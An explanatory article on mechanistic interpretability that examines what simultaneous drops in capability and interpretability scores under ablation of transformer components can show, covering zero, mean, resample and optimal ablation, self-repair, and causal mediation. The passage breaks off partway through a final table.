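# What a joint fall in capability and interpretability scores under ablation can and cannot show

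## What does it mean for both scores to fall when a part is removed?

In ablation, a researcher overwrites the output of one part of a trained neural network while it runs and measures what changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

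Suppose a language model answers 90% of the questions in a test correctly, and an explanation of the model scores 0.80 for how well it describes the model. A researcher then ablates one attention head, a small unit of which the model has hundreds. Accuracy falls to 70%, and the explanation score falls to 0.60. This familiar result is a joint drop, in which a capability metric (how well the model does the task) and an interpretability metric (how well an explanation fits the model, or how strongly an expected internal pattern is present) both fall after the same ablation.

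A fall in both scores may support the claim that the explanation has captured how the model does the task. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the interpretability score measures and how strong the claim is.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next token.

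The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. Each layer contains an attention block and then an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"). Leaving out a normalisation step, layer $\ell$ computes

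$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

So the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus the sum of everything the blocks have written so far.

An attention block has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information between positions. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens up to that point, called the attention pattern, which determines where it reads from. It then writes a transformed copy of what it read. GPT-2 small, an old model that is still a standard test subject, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers (its neurons), applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down. Roughly speaking, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu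 and colleagues, 2026), heads route and combine information, while MLP blocks often transform it and retrieve facts.

A claim to have removed a single head is worth checking, because the ablation is easy to get wrong even though this additive structure makes the head's output one term in a sum. Standard code joins the outputs of all the heads in a block and multiplies them by one shared matrix, so a researcher who overwrites a head-sized slice after that multiplication changes a mixture of all the heads' outputs. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code and compared it with the correct version on a copying task in GPT-2 small. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

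A circuit is a small set of components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of one behaviour. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. After "A B ... A", it raises the probability of "B". The circuit needs two attention heads. The first, in an early layer, records at each position which token came just before. The second, called the induction head, uses that information to attend to the B after the earlier A and promote it as the next token. Induction heads appear often in ablation research, probably because both the behaviour and the internal pattern are easy to score.

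### Four ways to remove a part

A transformer needs some number in every slot in order to run. "Removing" a component therefore means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the main options:

- **Zero ablation** replaces the output with zero.
- **Mean ablation** replaces it with the component's average output over a set of inputs.
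- **Resample ablation** replaces it with the component's output on another input, drawn at random.
- **Optimal ablation**, their own proposal, replaces it with whichever constant keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original's on average.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and the variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The replacement value can also do damage, so the same head may look more or less important depending on the ablation method.

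Ablation does not always lower performance. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a finding that 70–90% of the heads in BERT, an early transformer, can be removed with minimal loss. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), ablating a small set of heads raised the arithmetic accuracy of the model SmolLM3 from 70.4% to 83.5%. A 20-point fall from ablating one head is therefore a real finding about that head, at least under the ablation method used.

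### Removing a part after training, or before it

All four methods edit a trained model without retraining it, so the remaining components keep the weights they learned while the head was in place. Training a new model without the head is a different experiment, because that model may learn the same ability in another way.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, ran both kinds of experiment separately. They measured in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. When they removed induction heads from small trained models, in-context learning fell sharply. They also changed the architecture before training in ways that altered whether and when induction heads could form, and the jump in in-context learning changed accordingly.

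Later experiments show how much the rest of a model can change when one part is designed differently. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in head dedicated to copying. These models copied better than ordinary ones, but with that head available, the rest of the network developed only 4 induction heads, the usual mechanism for copying, compared with 13–15 in ordinary models.

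Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed a training signal instead of a part of the model. They trained a one-billion-parameter model that received no credit for predicting any token that an induction head could have predicted, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% below that of a normally trained model. Its accuracy was much closer to the normal model's on tasks they call abstractive, where the answer appears nowhere in the prompt (such as giving Egypt's capital after examples for Greece and China), averaging 19.5% over 34 tasks, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers also kept the correct answer out of the worked examples in the prompt, the altered model scored higher than the normal one, 22.1% against 15.1%.

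This is good evidence that a model can acquire abstractive abilities with little of the induction machinery. It doesn't show whether a normal model, which developed with that machinery, now depends on it. Ablating the machinery in the trained model can help answer that question, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could have acquired the abilities with so little of it.

The same ablation can also reduce capability by different amounts depending on how a model was trained. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copying exercises into the training text of some models, which reliably increased induction-head activity. They then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, both in these models and in models trained only on natural text. The natural-text models had the largest relative loss of in-context learning. Sabry and Belz interpret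 this as a sign that the extra induction heads were partly redundant, and that the copying exercises had made the induction pattern more visible without making the models rely on it more.

### What the second score measures

Capability metrics such as accuracy, loss and the log-probability of the right answer all measure how well the model does the task. Interpretability metrics have much less in common, so it helps to sort them into three kinds.

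**Presence of an internal pattern.** A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as part of speech or sentiment, off a model's internal activations. Its accuracy shows how easily the property can be read. Other scores of this kind look at attention patterns. For the prefix-matching score, researchers feed the model a sequence of $s$ random tokens and then repeat it. They measure how much attention a head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first:

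$$\text{PrefixMatching} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the weight from position $s+i$ to position $i+1$. A perfect induction pattern scores 1. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), eight small models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, against about 0.011 for a random head.

Scores like these can detect a pattern without establishing what it does in the model. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that attends to the right token and raises that token's probability, but prefix-matching scores measure only the attention. In Şahin and colleagues' altered model, 6 of the 10 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the correct token's probability. Probes have a similar limitation because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model may hold information that its later layers never use.

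**Faithfulness of an explanation.** These metrics test whether an explanation matches the computation that produces the behaviour. For a circuit, the usual test keeps the circuit running and replaces the outputs of everything outside it. Barez and colleagues define two scores, where $M$ is average task performance:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{everything outside the circuit ablated})}{M(\text{full model})}, \qquad \text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{circuit ablated})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

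If the full model scores 0.90 and the circuit alone scores 0.72, sufficiency is 0.80. Perfect scores are rare, and by the same survey's estimate, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

The explanation may also be text that the model writes itself. Many models produce a chain of thought, or written reasoning, before they answer. To test whether the answer depends on this reasoning, researchers cut it short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If the answer rarely changes, the written reasoning is a poor account of how the model reached it.

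An interpretability score can measure the quality of a description. For example, some tools break a model's activations into thousands of directions, called features, and a language model writes a short label for each, such as "references to legal contracts". An automated score then rates each label by how well it predicts where the feature is active in new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that a good score shows that the label separates active from inactive contexts, but does not confirm the feature's causal role. They also cite work that found high scores on random structure. Researchers can also use human readers, for instance by testing whether people predict a model's behaviour better with the explanation than without it.

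The meaning of a fall in the interpretability score from 0.80 to 0.60 depends on what the score measures. For a probe, it means the property has become harder to read from the activations. For a circuit, it means the proposed components now reproduce less of the behaviour. For a feature label, it may mean only that the feature now fires in different places, so a label written for the intact model no longer fits. Readers can't interpret a report that "interpretability fell" unless the paper also states which measure it used.

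### From two falls to five claims

Written out in full, the usual inference runs like this:

- *Premise A.* Removing the component lowers the capability score.
- *Premise B.* Removing the component lowers the interpretability score.
- *Premise C.* Both scores fall because what the interpretability score measures is part of how the model does the task.
- *Conclusion.* The explanation describes how the model does the task, and the component does the work that the explanation assigns to it.

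The experiment provides premises A and B, but the conclusion depends mostly on premise C. Premise C is easy to leave unstated because two scores falling together look like evidence for it.

People also draw conclusions of quite different sizes from the same pair of falls. In roughly rising order of strength:

1. **The component affects performance.** Ablating the head costs the model 20 points of accuracy.
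2. **The component affects the explanation score.** Ablating the head costs 0.20 on that scale.
3. **What the score measures helps to produce the performance.** If the score is prefix matching, then attending to the earlier occurrence of a token is part of how the model gets its answers right. Some of the head's effect on accuracy passes through that attention pattern.
4. **The component carries the mechanism described.** This particular head does the matching and copying that the explanation attributes to it, and that is why accuracy falls without it.
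5. **Interpretability and capability go together in general.** Models or components that are easier to explain also perform better, and damage to one tends to bring damage to the other.

Claims 1 and 2 describe what the experiment measures. They concern different scores, so neither is stronger than the other. Both hold only for the ablation method and prompts that the researcher used. Claims 3, 4 and 5 need further evidence.

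Huang's results illustrate what a careful study can show when it establishes only claim 1. After correcting the code, Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. The effect was solid, but the evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for an unrelated arithmetic task was weak, and it got weaker in a larger run. Huang ranks causal claims from correlation through "intervention effect" to "mechanistic role", classifies the result as an intervention effect, and declines to say that the heads compute induction.

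*Reading Without a Reader* draws a similarly cautious conclusion from ablating the single strongest induction head in several models. In OPT-125m, this impaired copying from context far more than ablating random heads did, although the effect was weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP block in the same layer impaired copying about as much or more. The paper concludes only that induction circuits play some causal part in in-context learning.

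Such restraint may not be typical. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the wording of each claim with what its method could establish. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Much of this came from words like "encodes" or "the circuit", and Joshi and colleagues attributed it more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. This was a pilot study, and sorting verbs by causal strength involves judgement, so the exact share matters less than how easily ordinary wording can turn claim 1 into claim 4.

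Unlike the other four claims, Claim 5 generalises over many components or many models. One joint drop is a single data point for it, and some other data points are evidence against it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes an experiment in which researchers ablated each of the 48 heads of a translation model in turn. Removing any one of 17 heads substantially reduced translation quality. Some of those 17 had attention patterns that were hard to interpret, and the model could do without some other heads whose patterns were clear.

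## What else does removing a part change?

Even the most modest conclusion from a joint drop, that the component affects performance, depends on how the researcher removed it. An ablation can miss the intended component or give later layers a value that distorts their output. Other components may also change their output in response, so the measured loss is smaller than the component's original contribution. Each of these problems can distort both the capability score and the interpretability score.

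### Ablating the wrong thing

Huang's study of GPT-2 small shows how easily an ablation can miss. Each of the 12 heads in an attention block produces a vector $z_h$ of 64 numbers. Multiplying the joined vectors by the shared output matrix amounts to giving each head its own slice of that matrix and adding up the results:

$$\text{Attn} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_O^{h}$$

Setting $z_3$ to zero before the multiplication removes the third head by deleting its term from the sum. The faulty code instead zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers in the total after the block had finished. Those 64 numbers contain a little of every head's output, and most of the third head's output remains in the other 704.

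This is why the faulty and correct versions gave almost unrelated results. Huang found the same in DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, where the correlation was 0.001 and the two top-five lists again had no head in common. The error is hard to notice because the code runs, scores fall, and some "heads" look much more important than others.

Even a correct ablation can show damage only on a score that has room to fall. Huang's copying prompts contained four common words, a full stop and then the first three words again, so the right continuation was the fourth word. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of these right, but scored 0.0% on the simple sums Huang used as a comparison task. Accuracy is a poor measure at both extremes. A model that gets every sum wrong can't do worse, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy might take the unchanged score as evidence that an ablation had spared arithmetic.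 When accuracy is near 100%, the model can become much less confident in the right word and still rank it first.

Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The model averaged −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic, so the score could fall on both tasks. Ablating one of the five selected heads lowered the copying score by 0.412 nats on average, which takes the typical probability of the right word from about 44% to about 29%.

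The much smaller figure for random heads came from 1,000 draws of five heads each. A second 1,000 draws, from the same layers as the selected five, averaged 0.051. None of the 2,000 draws reached 0.412. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same in both halves of the copying examples (rank correlation 0.974). The selected five heads clearly matter for the copying task, at least when a researcher zeroes them.

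It is much less clear whether the heads matter for copying in particular. Ablating them hurt copying by 0.139 nats more than it hurt arithmetic, but arithmetic still worsened by about 0.27 nats, two thirds as much as copying. About 8% of the random draws showed a gap at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 prompts per task, and the gap in that run shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the heads did appear to matter more for copying, with a gap of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

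Another reason for doubt about GPT-2 is that three of the five heads are in the first layer. An induction head has to use the output of a head in an earlier layer, so none of these three can be an induction head. They may record the previous token, which copying requires, or do early processing that almost every task requires. The second possibility would fit the loss in arithmetic.

### Putting in a misleading value

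Ablating random heads is a good control for the damage that any ablation does, but it doesn't solve another problem. Huang acknowledges that setting a head's output to exactly zero creates an activation that did not occur in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which tests circuits across tasks, likewise notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value.

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. In **deletion**, later layers lose the information that the component carried about the input. In **spoofing**, the replacement value inserts information of its own. This may cause the model to process the input as if it were a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the outputs of other components and put later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

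In their example, a model has two possible inputs and two possible answers, and relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. If that information is deleted, the best prediction gives each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69 nats. If the researcher instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer with complete certainty, and its loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the correct information, but only the first loss measures how much that information contributed to the model's performance.

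Optimal ablation, their proposed remedy, looks for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction on input $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ outputs the constant $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. Li and Janson start from the component's mean output and adjust it by gradient descent.

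In theory, no replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best constant. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so they can't do better. Resampling draws a random value, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. The best constant carries no more information about the input than these replacements do, so any extra loss they cause must come from spoofing.

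The extra loss is large. Li and Janson measured every head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. So for a typical component, nearly nine tenths of the effect measured with zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value.

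The ranking of components by importance also changed with the ablation method. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with its output on a prompt that was identical except for the names, which removes the relevant information and disturbs little else. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

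Interpretability scores have the same weakness, because testing a circuit's sufficiency means ablating everything outside it. Li and Janson compared the circuit earlier researchers had worked out by hand for this task with circuits found by an automated search. Under the other ablation methods, the search found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% lower loss than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. The hand-built circuit was the same in each comparison, so much of its apparent shortfall came from the values researchers had put into the rest of the model.

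In other experiments, the choice of replacement value made little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablating five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation. Ablating five random heads reduced it by about 6%.

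Agreement between zero and mean ablation is less reassuring than it seems, though. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on grammar tasks in several models. In five of them, the performance drops under the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. These models' average activations were very close to zero, so the two methods were doing almost the same thing and would share any spoofing. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, which is used in a great deal of ablation research and whose average activations are often well away from zero. In the same experiment, mean-ablating the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical pattern reduced performance by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for random units, which served as a control.

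Zero ablation can still support a modest conclusion. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it as a deliberately aggressive test and treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs those heads when they are switched off completely.

Because optimal ablation searches for the value that best preserves the model's predictions, it might succeed by activating a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson accept that this is possible but think it unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

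Research on activation patching, a related intervention, gives some idea of the risk. Researchers insert activations from another input to see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions of this kind push activations outside their natural distribution. Sometimes this is harmless because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. In other cases, it can activate hidden pathways that produce the expected answer but that the model never normally uses.

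Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test for this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed silent on every ordinary test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they used a method that searches for the best direction to intervene on. When the planted pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, 81–100% of the method's successes relied mostly on those pathways. Two standard measures of how far the inserted activation lay from natural ones did worse than chance at picking out the misleading successes on this task.

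Unmodified models looked much better. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later units leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task when the search could not use the directions known to carry the answer. These figures may be too low, because the check can miss a pathway whose units each stay within their usual range. The results come from patching, so they apply only loosely to ablation, but they suggest that a value found by search needs more checking than a simple average does.

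### When other components make up for the loss

Ablation can hide a component's importance as well as exaggerate it. After an ablation, later components often change their output, which restores some of the lost behaviour. Researchers call this self-repair.

The first well-known case came from the "Mary and John" task. GPT-2 small has several name mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When researchers removed the three main ones in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5%. Some heads that had contributed a little became the main contributors, and the researchers named these backup name movers. Other heads, the negative name movers, normally reduce the preference for the right name. After the removal they reduced it less, and one began to increase it.

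In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar with whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They also found that late MLP blocks tend to lower the probability of whichever token the model currently ranks highest. Both effects appeared in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for a model to learn backups.

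According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of self-repair to normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream. If removing a large output makes the stream smaller, rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Another part came from neurons that counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is removed. The study concluded that self-repair was noisy and probably had no single explanation.

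Ahmad and colleagues think that most of it does have one. They start from the point that an ordinary ablation only compares the model with and without the component. One backup might switch on when the main component fails, while another might always respond in proportion to the main component's signal. The two could look identical after a single ablation, so a researcher has to turn the signal down gradually to tell them apart.

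They did this on a task where models judge statements true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each of four models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families), they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for 53–57% of the model's total preference for the right verdict. They then set the core's activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

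where $m$ is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement being tested. The number $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = +1$ the core keeps its normal value, and at $\lambda = -1$ it takes the partner's value. At $\lambda = 0$ it sits at the midpoint and favours neither statement.

Any ablation corresponds to some dose. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ gives $\lambda = 2(m - v)/\Delta$. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a core neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner:

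| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | −3 | +3 |
| 3 (mean of a balanced set) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (resampled from a true statement) | +1 | −1 |
| 2 (resampled from a false statement) | −1 | +1 |

Only mean ablation removes the signal in the usual sense. Zero ablation produces a "false" signal three times as strong as normal, which more than reverses the correct signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one. Resampling either leaves the signal unchanged or completely reverses it, depending on which statement the researcher happens to draw.

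In real data, though, different pairs have different midpoints. When a pair's two activations are close together, even a small difference between the overall mean and that pair's midpoint produces a large dose. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation sometimes gave doses with magnitudes as high as 5.1.

Next they measured how later components responded. For a later component $r$, they held the core at dose $\lambda$, replaced $r$'s activation with its value on the partner statement, and recorded how much the margin for the right verdict fell. Call this fall $E_r(\lambda)$. A positive value means that $r$ was supporting the right verdict, and a negative value means that $r$ was working against it. Within the natural range, from $\lambda = -1$ to $+1$, they found that it roughly followed a straight line:

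$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is the component's contribution when the core favours neither side. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how that contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a positive slope a relay, because it passes on the core's signal, and a component with a negative slope a counterweight.

One neuron in Gemma contributed about −2.1 in the intact model, pushing against the right verdict, and about +1.1 with the core fully reversed. On a straight line between those points, it would contribute about −0.5 at a dose of zero. If an ablation landed there, the neuron would still push against the right verdict, only less strongly, but the gain of 1.6 would make it look as if it had started compensating for the loss. The neuron had been responding to the core all along, and the ablation removed much of what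 it was responding to.

Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. A nonzero slope doesn't show that a component's response follows a straight line, since a component that switched on suddenly could also have one. Ahmad and colleagues got better evidence by fitting each line at doses of $+1$, $0$ and $-1$, then using it to predict the response at $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The median error was 9% of the component's range. As they say, the new doses lie between the fitted ones, so the test shows a smooth response but doesn't rule out smooth curves other than a straight line.

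Two further findings support the view that the opposition exists before any ablation. The model's weights alone partly predicted the size of a component's slope, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Versions of the models without instruction training also responded the same way. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the components checked, although the researchers warn that it could matter more when a signal is deleted than when it is swapped.

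They also went back to the name movers in GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads in the published circuit that come late enough to respond, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. A negative name mover had the steepest slope, at −0.886, which was seven times as steep as the next. Two of the published backup heads showed no measurable response.

This may not explain self-repair in general. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) calls a backup head in the same circuit dormant. The head's direct contribution rose from +0.07 to +0.21 after researchers removed the main name movers. It helped slightly from the start, so "opposition" doesn't describe it. Its behavior could still fit Ahmad and colleagues' law, since a component can have a negative slope and a positive contribution at the same time. But two measurements are too few to distinguish that from a head that switches on.

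*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports more gradual changes. As researchers removed ten retrieval heads from the model Pythia-410M one at a time, the heads that normally suppress copying lost almost all of their effect, as expected if they constantly oppose it. Backup heads also contributed more as the removals went on. The suppressing heads still responded when researchers removed only their direct input from the retrieval heads, but the backup heads did not. So the two kinds of repair seem to work through different routes, even if both turn out to be proportional.

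There is good evidence that a fair amount of self-repair is opposition that existed before the ablation. The evidence that this explains all self-repair is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues studied one kind of judgement in detail, plus ten heads in one small model, and they say their results don't rule out components that activate only after an ablation.

### How this affects a pair of scores

In the opening example, ablating a head by setting its output to zero lowered accuracy from 90% to 70% and the explanation score from 0.80 to 0.60. Suppose the explanation score comes from a probe trained on a later layer of the intact model. If zero is an unusual output for this head, every later layer gets an unusual input. Neither those layers nor the probe learned to handle such activations, so the model's answers and the probe's readings both get worse. If the researcher repeated the ablation with the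 best constant instead of zero and got an accuracy of 87% and an explanation score of 0.78, most of both drops would have come from the choice of zero.

Comparing the head with random heads wouldn't necessarily expose this. A researcher who picks the heads with the largest drops will tend to pick heads for which zero is an especially bad substitute, and these will look exceptional next to random ones. A faulty ablation of the kind Huang found is worse, because both scores would then reflect damage to a mixture of twelve heads rather than to the one head the paper named.

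Self-repair can have the opposite effect and make two related scores diverge. By the necessity score from the previous section, the three main name movers would score only 0.05, because the model kept 95% of its preference for the right name without them. If the interpretability metric were the share of that preference that comes directly from these three heads, it would fall to zero. The heads produced much of the preference in the intact model, but a researcher who saw capability barely change while the interpretability score collapsed might wrongly conclude that the explanation had little to do with how that model works.

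The two scores can also fall by different amounts because they are measured at different points in the network. Repair takes place in later layers, so a probe just after the ablated component measures the full loss, while the model's final answer reflects what is left after the repair. A probe near the output might show hardly any fall. Even without repair, an interpretability score can fall more than accuracy if accuracy is near its ceiling. On Huang's copying task, an ablation could make the model much less confident, and lower a graded explanation score with it, while accuracy stayed close to 99.5%.

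Finally, the same ablation delivers a larger dose on some prompts than on others. When Ahmad and colleagues mean-ablated one of the name movers, the dose fell outside the natural range for 40% of the prompt pairs. Both scores could fall most on those prompts. A researcher who saw the two falls match prompt by prompt might take this as strong evidence that they are connected, even though the unusually large dose could have caused both.

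## Does a fall in both scores show that one causes the other?

Suppose a researcher has avoided all of these problems, and accuracy and the explanation score still fall on exactly the same prompts. This is weaker evidence than it seems for claim 3, that what the explanation score measures helps to produce the performance, because one intervention can have two independent effects. For example, a power cut stops the fridge and the kitchen clock at the same moment, even though the clock doesn't keep the fridge running.

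### Three structures behind a joint drop

Let $A$ be 1 if the researcher ablates the component and 0 if the model is intact, let $M$ be the variable the explanation is about, and let $Y$ be the model's performance. In the induction circuit, for example, the researcher ablates the early head that records the previous token. $M$ is then whether the later induction head attends to the right place, and $Y$ is whether the model continues the repeated text correctly.

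The ablated head has to come before whatever $M$ measures. If the researcher instead overwrote the induction head's output, that head's attention pattern would stay the same, because a head computes its pattern before its output.

At least three causal structures would make both variables fall:

- $A \to M \to Y$. Without the early head, the induction head attends to the wrong place, and the model gets the continuation wrong for that reason. This is claim 3.
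- $A \to Y \to M$. The ablation makes the answer wrong, and the wrong answer lowers the explanation score. This can happen when a model writes its explanation after answering, since an explanation of a wrong answer will probably get a poor rating.
- $A \to M$ and $A \to Y$ separately. The induction head might use the early head's output to find its place while some other component uses it to produce the continuation. The ablation might also lower the model's overall capability, on which both scores depend.

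A network's layers run in a fixed order, which rules out $A \to Y \to M$ when $M$ is an internal activation that the model computes before it answers. That path is possible when the answer has several tokens, because each token the model produces becomes part of its input, and a wrong first token can change later attention patterns.

A model can also combine these structures, with part of the accuracy loss passing through $M$ and the rest occurring by other routes. Asking how much of the loss passes through $M$ is therefore more useful than asking whether any of it does.

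### Total, direct and indirect effects

The standard way to make this precise uses potential outcomes: the values a variable would take under different conditions, including conditions that never occurred. For a single prompt, let $M(a)$ be the value of $M$ when the ablation status is $a$, and let $Y(a, m)$ be the performance when the ablation status is $a$ and $M$ has the value $m$. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, define three effects:

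$$\text{Total:}\quad \tau = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$$
$$\text{Indirect:}\quad \delta(a) = Y(a, M(1)) - Y(a, M(0))$$
$$\text{Direct:}\quad \zeta(a) = Y(1, M(a)) - Y(0, M(a))$$

The total effect is the difference in the answer between the intact model and the ablated one, which, as McGrath and colleagues point out, is what an ordinary ablation measures. The indirect effect is the change in the answer when the ablation status is fixed and only $M$ changes, from its value in the intact model to its value in the ablated model. The direct effect is the change when $M$ is fixed and only the ablation status changes. It includes every route from the ablation to the answer that bypasses $M$, however many components are on that route.

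The total effect is the sum of an indirect effect and a direct effect with opposite ablation statuses: $\tau = \delta(1) + \zeta(0) = \delta(0) + \zeta(1)$. If the ablation has an indirect effect through $M$, then $M$ is a mediator and claim 3 is true.

Interpretability papers often use "indirect effect" in a different sense. In the usual set-up, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied to gender bias in language models, the cause is the input and the mediators are the model's components. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes the indirect effect as the change in the output when researchers replace a component's value. By that definition, every ablation measures an indirect effect of the input through the component. But $M$ lies further along, between the component and the output, so a paper can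 correctly report a large indirect effect for a head and have no evidence for claim 3.

### One hundred prompts

Suppose the researcher tests the model on 100 prompts. Before the ablation, the induction head attends to the right place and the model answers correctly on every prompt, so $M$ and $Y$ both equal 1. After the ablation, both equal 0 on the same 50 prompts and 1 on the other 50.

In world A, the answer follows the attention pattern, so $Y = M$. In world B, the answer doesn't depend on the pattern, and the ablation breaks the two through different components.

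The data are identical in the two worlds, so no analysis of the data can distinguish between the worlds. In both, $M$ and $Y$ are perfectly correlated across prompts after the ablation. A bigger sample wouldn't help, since 10,000 prompts with the same even split would fit both worlds equally well.

To tell the two worlds apart, the researcher can ablate the head again while restoring $M$ by copying in the induction head's attention weights from the intact run. In world A, accuracy returns to 100%. In world B, accuracy stays at 50% because the separate damage remains. This run measures $Y(1, M(0))$, the missing term in $\delta(1)$. The average indirect effect is a loss of 50 points in world A and zero in world B.

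Restoring $M$ can't distinguish world B from the structure $A \to Y \to M$, because accuracy stays at 50% in both. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to restore the right answer and see whether $M$ comes back.

The researcher can also leave the head intact and give $M$ the value it had in the ablated model, which measures $Y(0, M(1))$. In worlds A and B, this leads to the same conclusion as restoring $M$. In other cases it may not. Suppose there is a further variable, $N$, that the ablation breaks on the same 50 prompts:

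| How the model gets the right answer | Accuracy with the head ablated and $M$ restored | Accuracy with the head intact and $M$ broken |
|---|---|---|
| It needs $M$ (world A) | 100% | 50% |
| It doesn't use $M$ (world B) | 50% | 100% |
| It needs both $M$ and $N$ | 50% | 50% |
| It needs either $M$ or $N$ | 100% | 100% |

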